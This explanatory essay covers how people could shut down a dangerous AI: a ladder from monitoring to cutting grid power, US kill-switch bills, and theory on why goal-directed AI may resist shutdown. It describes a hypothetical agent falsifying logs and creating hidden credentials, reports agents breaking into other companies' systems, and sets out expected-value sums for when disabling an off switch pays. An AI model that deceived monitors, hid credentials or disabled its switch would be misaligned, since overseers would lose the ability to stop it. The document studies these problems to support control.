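### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a series of steps. People would normally start at the top of this table and move down only when a step failed.

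| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on equipment the developer doesn't control |
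| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | Officials have to reach many private companies, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or don't fit |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers outside the US |

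Cutting the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most harmful step. There are already signs of problems with the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues say agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why people might resort to cutting power at the grid. The developer may be unwilling to act, perhaps because of the money at stake. It may be unable to act. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each problem had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would arise together in only one emergency in 10,000. But a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and feeding them false data. Colgan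 and colleagues say a hostile system would try to do this.

### An agent on leased servers

Their main example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model from a leading developer and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a *colocation* data centre, which houses equipment for many customers.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments that look like consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong and the first step fails. The second step fails because the agent has created extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. At the third step, the developer has no control over the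 adapted agent or the servers it runs on, because its licence only limits what the firm may build and sell.

The building's operator could also stop it. If the operator knew which racks the firm was leasing, it could cut the power to those racks without affecting other customers. But the firm pays its bills and its records look normal, so the operator might reasonably want a court order before switching off a customer's equipment.

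American judges can issue emergency orders within a day, but someone first has to bring them evidence, a defendant and a legal ground. Even one day can be too long. In the earlier example of an agent that needs 48 hours to copy itself to hidden machines, staff stopped it after 43 hours, of which they spent six deciding what to do. If they had needed 24 hours to get a court order instead, the total would have been:

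12 + 24 + 24 + 1 = 61 hours

The shutdown would have come 13 hours too late. Asking the utility to cut grid power instead would probably not save time, because the building has a backup supply, and it would affect every customer in the building. A law for this case should therefore give officials a quick way to order the building's operator to act, with the utility only in support.

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could undermine an order to cut the power, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power that keeps a site running without the grid, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to carry out the order. They find current policy proposals insufficient because these focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

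### Existing powers to disconnect data centres

Grid operators and utilities can already make some data centres stop drawing grid power, but legislators and regulators created these powers to prevent blackouts. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies mainly to new customers that want at least 75 megawatts. Before such a customer connects, its utility must arrange a way to cut the customer's power in an emergency, once the grid operator is already imposing blackouts. The operator can also have large customers use less power or switch to backup generators when supplies are short.

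*Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) describes a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant at Freestone. The state's utility commission approved it in May on condition that it can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. Because the campus may choose backup power, which would keep every chip running, the condition doesn't guarantee a shutdown in an AI emergency, though 30 minutes would be an excellent response time.

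Two data centres beside a wind farm in Armstrong County got the same rule, and the second must also shed its entire load. For grid purposes, a site sheds its load when it stops drawing power from the grid, so one with enough generators could presumably comply without stopping any AI, even though this added requirement sounds more like an off switch.

A contract can also let a utility cut a site's power. SMARTmania's Czech report *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností* describes a campus that OpenAI plans in Effingham County, Georgia. The campus should need about 3,200 megawatts when complete, and Georgia Power may reduce its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. That would leave 2,200 megawatts, 22 times what the site in the earlier fuel example uses, and OpenAI could presumably choose which models to keep running.

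The Department of Energy's emergency orders to the grid operator PJM also leave data centres free to run on their own generators. Hohmann's *Federal government declares POWER GRID EMERGENCY across 13 states and D.C* reports that the department issued another order for 13 to 16 October 2026, during unusually warm weather. Hohmann, a newsletter writer hostile to data centres, expects officials to ration homes' electricity before that of data centres, but offers no evidence for this. Regulators disagree about how much to ask of data centres. Kyrylenko's *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (2026) reports that federal regulators rejected a plan that same month to make data centres bear more of the burden of shortages.

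The department issues its orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it require temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. Congress wrote the section to keep electricity flowing. If the government used it to stop an AI when electricity was plentiful, it would be relying on an untested reading of the law, and the data centre's owner would probably sue.

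These powers could still help someone drafting a shutdown law. They have already led to control equipment, agreed procedures and a 30-minute deadline at some very large sites. Legislators could add a second kind of call, for AI emergencies, that required the site to switch off its computers rather than run them on backup power. That call still wouldn't cover an AI agent running on a few leased racks in a smaller building.

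### The bills in Congress

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want a kill switch have not made clear who would use it, what it would shut off or when that would be justified. The bills differ on these points. The table draws on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

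| Bill | What it would require | Who could order a stop | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies must be able to suspend or shut down their systems | The homeland security secretary | In the House since 23 July |
| Frontier Act | Developers must undergo audits and risk assessments | The commerce secretary | In the House since July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Anyone selling an advanced model in the US must give it a kill switch | The company | Failed to get fast-track approval in the Senate on 16 September |
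| Stop Rogue AI Act | The National Institute of Standards and Technology must develop ways to find and control agents | Nobody | Announced on 9 September, but not yet introduced a week later |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, goes into the most detail about shutdown. It would apply to companies that offer others AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from them. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill doesn't mention electricity. As DW explains, the "switch" would mean disabling or throttling technical processes.

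Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the secretary could order the shutdown of an AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
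- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second requires that someone has already been harmed, so an order could come before anyone is. The company would have to obey at once, even while challenging the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold would owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days, though the fine would matter much less to a bigger company.

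The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights after an order. Investigators would need the weights, but someone would have to guard them.

The order might not reach the agent on the leased servers. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from the technology, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The developer probably earns enough to be covered, but it has no control over the agent, so the secretary could send it a lawful order that it couldn't carry out.

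Another gap is that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The department could argue, probably correctly, that the agents had left the test once they were on another company's servers, but lawyers could spend valuable hours arguing about it.

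The reporting deadline is also slow. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department. OpenAI had recorded its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. If the bill had been law and the breach had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to tell the department by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the agency but more than two months after the break-in.

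The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before an incident occurred. But a power over development may not cover a finished model that another firm is already running.

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies. John Kennedy, the Republican senator behind it, asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which lets one senator block a bill. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Paul's question is fair, because the duty is broadly worded. The House bill's two money thresholds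 would address much of his concern, but they would also exempt smaller firms with dangerous agents.

The Stop Rogue AI Act might help at the first two steps of the ladder, though it wouldn't give anyone an off switch. Its guidelines would cover how organisations can track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly advises companies to list all their agents and give each its own identity, so that they can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the rest. Separate identities would also make it harder for an agent to act unnoticed through its owner's account.

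None of these bills looks close to becoming law. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the November elections.

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it focused on the most expensive models whether or not anyone was using them for something risky. Unlike the House bill, the California bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the equipment a customer was using, if that customer rented enough computing to train such a model. This would have given the people nearest to the breakers, at the fourth step, the ability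 to shut down equipment, but the requirement would not have covered a customer with only a few racks.

### What people could build beforehand

The researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher have proposed a more ambitious preparation, an *Off Switch* consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use internationally. They expect it to lead to a coordinated halt at some point, but governments could build it without deciding to use it. A government that doubted AI was dangerous could still want the option.

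The kind of kill switch described in the House bill stops one company's system. The Off Switch would have to work at every large site in every participating country, so governments would need to know where the chips were, who controlled them and whether they had stopped.

A complete power cut would be one of the easier things to verify. Inspectors could visit a data centre and check that staff had disconnected both the main supply and the backup. They could then seal the connections and return from time to time. Between visits, they could use satellites to check for heat from the cooling equipment.

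It would be much harder to verify that a site was only running harmless work. Suppose a government allowed a 100-megawatt data centre to stay open for weather forecasts, and inspectors could measure its electricity use to within 1%, or 1 megawatt. A server that can run a copy of a model like Mistral Large 4 needs somewhere around 7 kilowatts:

1,000 kW ÷ 7 kW ≈ 140 servers

About 140 copies could run within the margin of error, so an electricity meter is far better at confirming that a building is drawing no power than at showing what is running in a busy one. To verify partial limits, inspectors would need to monitor the chips themselves.

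An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, argues that governments should treat electricity as one point of control among several. Its case is that different safeguards fail for different reasons. Smugglers can get around controls on chips, and competition can wear down a company's own rules, but neither of these gives a large data centre a new power supply. Suppose chip controls had a 20% chance of failing and power controls a 30% chance. If the failures were independent, both would fail together 6% of the time:

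0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

If power controls failed every time chip controls did, the chance of both failing would be 20%, and adding power controls would not reduce the risk. The essay says only that the failures may be "partly correlated", which would put the chance between 20% and the figure for independent failures. It also acknowledges that developers could avoid such controls by generating their own electricity or spreading the computing over many sites.

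Governments probably have more influence over a site's electricity before the site is built. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting to connect grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 474 in June 2026, and about 90% of it was for data centres. The state then froze new permits. McEntush attributes the freeze to speculative projects, local complaints and the coming election, so Texas wasn't trying to make AI safer. But a state that can refuse a connection can also attach conditions to it, such as a manual switch after the backup supply and a staff member on site who knows how to use it. These would cost little in a new building, and an official who needed to stop an AI there wouldn't have to negotiate for access during the emergency.

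### Who might misuse the switch, and who might ignore it

A government with the power to shut down a dangerous AI could also use that power against a political opponent's AI. The House bill gives some protection, since the secretary would have to report each order to Congress and the company could go to court. But the company's first appeal would be to the same secretary who issued the order. The grounds for an order are also broad. One is concealing an "intention" from a monitor, which many models might do at some point, depending on how the secretary interpreted that word.

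On the other hand, the US government already has indirect ways to take a model away from its users. Export controls made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 for nineteen days in June 2026, though Congress hadn't passed any shutdown law. A law with stated grounds and deadlines might restrain officials more than their existing powers do, if Congress also limited the use of those powers to shut down models. Kennedy's approach avoids the problem of restraining officials by leaving the decision to the companies, but they would lose money by shutting a model down. IT Brew raises a similar question about AI inside business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of technology might claim the right to shut it off.

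Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in their Washington Examiner article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). If hospitals and power companies relied on a model, an attacker who got hold of its switch could harm them by turning the model off, without needing to corrupt it. An AI might also attack its own switch, since agents that can break out of a test may be able to disable a shutdown program too.

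Engineers can reduce both dangers by making the last switch manual. Neither a hacker abroad nor an AI can directly open or jam a breaker that has no network connection, although either might deceive the person standing next to it. A manual switch is slower than an automatic one, so a site would ideally have both and use the manual breaker if the software failed. Hospitals and power companies need a fallback. Under the House bill, the secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

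Other countries would also have to be willing to stop. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, told Fox News that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, she says emergency shutdowns at different layers would help with some problems but not all.

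If one company's agent is breaking into hospitals, switching it off for a week would hardly affect competition with China, and the company's other models could keep working. But a country that alone halted all advanced AI development for a long time could lose its lead while the danger continued elsewhere. Toner doesn't think the answer is to trust China, but she also rejects the argument that American companies must take enormous risks because Chinese companies will if they don't. Inspections of disconnected data centres would reduce the need for trust, though each government would have to let the other's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

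## Why a goal could give a machine a reason to keep its power on

A manual breaker, a court order and an inspection all work better if the AI doesn't interfere. People give two arguments for expecting it to interfere, and often confuse them. One is that an intelligent machine would have a drive to live, as animals do. The other is that a machine can achieve almost any goal better if it stays on, so it could have a reason to protect its power supply even if it didn't value its own existence.

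### The drive to live and the unfetched coffee

Animals avoid death because ancestors that avoided it left more offspring. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both objected that machines, which engineers build, have no such history and can be intelligent without wanting to survive or to dominate anyone. On this view, people who expect an intelligent machine to try to survive are attributing human motives to it.

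The fact that machines did not evolve is a good answer to the argument that they would have a built-in drive to survive. Chess programs can beat any human player, but they do not resist being shut down. Language models may be different because they learn from human writing, which includes many people who fear death and fictional machines that refuse to shut down. A model could imitate that behaviour without having evolved it.

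In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued, without relying on evolution, that staying on is useful to a machine with a goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his point as saying that a robot could be completely indifferent between life and death and still have to avoid death whenever dying would stop it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shortened this to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the longer version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. A sufficiently intelligent machine told to fetch coffee will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes part of the job. Russell says the same of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

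Nick Bostrom gave the general version of this argument, the thesis of instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that some means help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Pinker and LeCun's objection doesn't apply to this thesis, because it doesn't require fear or ambition. It requires a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal and can foresee that someone may switch it off. A chess program looks ahead only to moves on the board, so it can't foresee someone closing the laptop.

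Electricity comes under two of Bostrom's headings, self-preservation and resource acquisition, because a machine needs power to stay on and can run more chips with more of it. A machine may have a reason to keep its current supply but little reason to get more, for example if its job is to translate one book and it only needs to stay on until it finishes. A machine whose job is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use any amount of power indefinitely.

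All this assumes that the system is organised around a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these scenarios picture a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues. A chat model, by contrast, picks its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation. That describes a model answering one question reasonably well, but it fits less well when a harness calls the model thousands of times for one task, because the instructions and the record of past steps keep directing it towards the same result. Even then, as Conitzer points out, the instructions aren't the only influence on what a model does.

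### When preventing shutdown pays

Having a reason to stay on doesn't mean that resisting shutdown is worth the trouble. For a machine that weighs its options by expected results, preventing shutdown pays when:

chance of shutdown × value lost if it happens > cost of preventing it

"Value" here means progress towards the machine's goal, and may have nothing to do with what is good for people. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. On the simple account given by the inequality, an action promotes a goal if it raises expected progress towards it.

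Take a machine whose goal is to sort as many laboratory samples as it can by Friday. It expects to sort another 500. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off now, in which case nobody will sort the rest. Disabling the switch would certainly work, but would take as long as sorting 20 samples:

0.10 × 500 = 50 samples, which is more than 20

On average, the machine gets more samples by preventing shutdown. If the chance of shutdown were only 2%, the expected loss would be 10 samples, and the machine would do better to keep working than to prevent shutdown.

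Now suppose that the chance of shutdown is 10% again, but staff have a 30% chance of catching the machine as it tampers with the switch, and would then certainly turn it off. The expected cost of tampering becomes:

0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 20 = 164 samples

That is over three times the expected loss from leaving the switch alone. But if a more capable machine could cut the risk of being caught to 5%, its expected loss from tampering would be 0.05 × 500 + 0.95 × 20 = 44 samples, slightly less than the 50 from doing nothing. The same goal can therefore lead one machine to comply and a more capable one to resist, so testing only the first could miss the resistance.

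| Situation | Expected loss if it leaves the switch alone | Expected cost of disabling it | Does disabling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of shutdown | 50 samples | 20 | Yes |
| 2% chance of shutdown | 10 | 20 | No |
| 10% chance, 30% risk of getting caught | 50 | 164 | No |
| 10% chance, 5% risk of getting caught | 50 | 44 | Yes |
| 10% chance, another copy takes over and only 5 samples are lost | 0.5 | 20 | No |

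In the last row, work toward the goal continues after the machine stops, as it does when a new harness resumes the work of one of Anthropic's crash-proofed agents. Crash-proofing makes an agent harder to stop for good, but it also gives each instance less reason to resist being switched off, because little of the goal's value is lost. This helps least in an emergency. If people switch a system off because they think its goal is dangerous, they won't let another copy carry on with it, and the value lost goes back up to 500 samples.

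### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The inequality requires a known goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for results that hold across many goals. They used *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state a number, its reward, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time.

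In a small example, an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two spots where it can stay as long as it likes. It maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent should stay on in the other four. If the room had 99 spots and every place had a different reward, shutdown would be best in only one of every 100 assignments.

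Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states. They prove that when shutdown is a dead end and the agent could settle in several other places, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour settling elsewhere as favour shutdown, and usually more do. Their example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

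They also give a definition of power, the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from that state − reward for being there already)

The average is over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In this sense, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power, though not necessarily power over anyone.

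The theorem covers less than its title may suggest:

- It describes optimal policies, and real systems learn policies that are rarely optimal.
- The agent always knows exactly which state it is in, which is seldom true outside a game.
- The main result about shutdown is for agents that care about the long run. If the agent in the small example cared only about its very next reward, shutdown would have the same chance of being best as any other first move.
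- It counts reward functions without saying which ones developers will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

They only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking takes power away from anyone else. The shutdown state in the theorem is also a dead end, whereas a power cut leaves the weights intact and so is often closer to a pause.

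### What the philosophical critics get right

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. He separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. Having resources may be useful to Sia, but whether it is rational for her to pursue them depends on what she would have to give up, the risks and her other options. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his own goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. If Sia only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

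Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged, and give them more choices later. But he finds that such an agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth", which at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

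One reply is that nobody builds AIs with random desires. Randomly drawn desires are as likely to favour Sia being off as on, but companies pay for AIs that get things done, which usually takes time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, that if a goal takes time, stopping early reduces how much of it the agent achieves. But it also says that knowing the direction of an effect without knowing its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems right, because we know only that the value lost in the inequality is above zero, not whether it exceeds what the agent would lose by resisting.

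Gallow also rejects the common claim that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, he says, so the claim assumes something about the agent's desires. His objection holds for some costs. But the sample-sorting machine's goal is to sort samples, so the cost of resisting is the samples left unsorted, and being better at avoiding detection would reduce that number. When we know an agent's goal, we can sometimes say that the cost will fall as its intelligence rises.

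In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes catastrophe likely. He writes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says the argument for catastrophe also has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks that neither informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows this.

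He has three objections to the theorem. The first is that it is about the wrong thing. An agent's avoidance of shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it once it was already seeking control of humanity, but not why it would seek control in the first place. This is a strong objection to using the theorem in an argument about human extinction. It is a much weaker objection to using the theorem to think about off switches, because there shutdown avoidance is what needs explaining.

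In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. I see no good reply to this from a defender of the counting argument.

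Russell's coffee argument avoids that objection because it doesn't depend on counting states. A machine in Dreamland doesn't fetch coffee, so a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has the same reason to stay out of Dreamland as to stay on.

Thorstad's last objection concerns the shuffling of rewards. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most shuffles of those numbers would make it stay on, because it acts on the values it has. Similarly, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most shuffles of his values would make him prefer a crime, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing gave him decent values, and he expects training to do something similar for a superintelligent AI.

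How far training can do that is an empirical question. Thorstad acknowledges that simple systems have learned the wrong goals. One agent meant to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He thinks language models are less prone to this because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But a good answer in a chat doesn't show what an agent will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were far more capable than GPT-4o.

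In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute a different item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will try to keep its goals. Rationality about means requires an agent to take the steps needed to achieve its goals. A medical student who wants to be a doctor has to study for her exams. If she stops wanting to be a doctor and stops studying, she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. Likewise, they argue, an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to pursue a goal it still has.

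One commenter on the forum LessWrong called this a debate over words. He wrote that the agents to worry about want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him want to kill, because he would have foreseen the murders. A system that rates every action by its effect on coffee deliveries would also give a low rating to "stop caring about coffee", whatever philosophers call that. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, their argument doesn't remove a machine's reason to avoid an ordinary shutdown, because the machine still has its goal when someone goes to turn it off. Their argument matters more when developers want to switch a model off to retrain it.

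In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but says it may predict little, because people can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are also the agents that people would find hardest to turn off.

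### The off-switch game

So far, the machine's goal has been fixed, and the person at the switch has only been an obstacle to that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

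Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it waits, and the human reliably allows good plans and stops bad ones, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good does better by leaving its off switch alone and letting the human decide. If she lets it go ahead, the plan was good, and if she stops it, she has saved it from doing harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. This works only if her decision depends on whether the plan is good. A robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to a lightning strike,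 which would stop good and bad plans alike.

People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

That is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. Above that error rate, the robot serves the human better by ignoring her. The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident in its plan:

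| Robot's chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Human error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by waiting as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. This rule is sensible when the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly 99% sure of itself would deny competent adults an off switch too.

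A designer could make the robot less sure of what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is more willing to accept shutdown but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn her wishes from that source, and then decide for itself. A later study, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

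*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an AI may have read a report showing that its plan is worth +10. The human hasn't seen the report and would sensibly stop the plan. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0, while disabling the switch is worth 10. The AI loses this reason if the human knows everything it knows, because it can then safely leave the decision to her. But as AIs do more work faster, people will probably know a smaller share of what the AIs know.

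The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human. A machine whose only goal is to get coffee learns nothing useful from a person trying to switch it off, so the original inequality applies again.

### Machines that wouldn't mind

Other designs try to remove the value a machine would lose by being off. One adjusts the machine's goal so that it scores equally well whether or not someone presses the switch, so resisting isn't worth even a little effort. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this approach in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot also has no reason to keep the switch working, and a slight advantage to either option could decide which it chooses.

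The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving machines *incomplete preferences*. If his machine were going to be shut down on Monday, it would prefer sorting 500 samples first to sorting 400. But it would have no preference between sorting 500 samples before a Monday shutdown and sorting 600 before a Tuesday shutdown. This differs from indifference, because adding a small bonus to one option wouldn't make the machine prefer it. Similarly, someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music usually still can't choose after the law firm offers another £10 a month. The machine would therefore work hard for as long as it was on, but wouldn't give up anything to move its shutdown from Monday to Tuesday. It is not yet known whether training can reliably produce such preferences in a very capable system.

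Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further in his paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He develops an idea, which others had also discussed, of making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would pursue its secondary goal, useful work, only if it couldn't get itself turned off. It would run inside two nested sandboxes, or closed-off software environments, with an off button between them. Engineers would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one just weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability could get out and reach the button.

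For example, engineers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down if the AI visits it. An AI whose goal was to be shut down could then achieve it as soon as it gained unrestricted access to the internet, and would have no reason to do anything else there. If OpenAI had built its agents this way and the design had worked, they would have shut themselves down on the day they got onto the internet, before they reached Hugging Face.

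Conitzer describes several ways this could go wrong. The AI might turn itself off by blowing up the world, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. It might spend weeks rearranging its surroundings to suit its plan. People might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until it no longer gave a useful warning. They might also depend on an AI for years before it found the button. An AI might even misbehave on purpose to make people cut its power.

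He gives an informal proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, but it needs four assumptions:

1. Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI with abilities between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI does escape and press the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

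All four are demanding, and the last is about people's self-restraint. Even so, the design has an advantage over the off-switch game, because it doesn't require anyone to judge correctly whether the AI should be off. Conitzer presents it as an extra safeguard.

### From a reason to a successful escape

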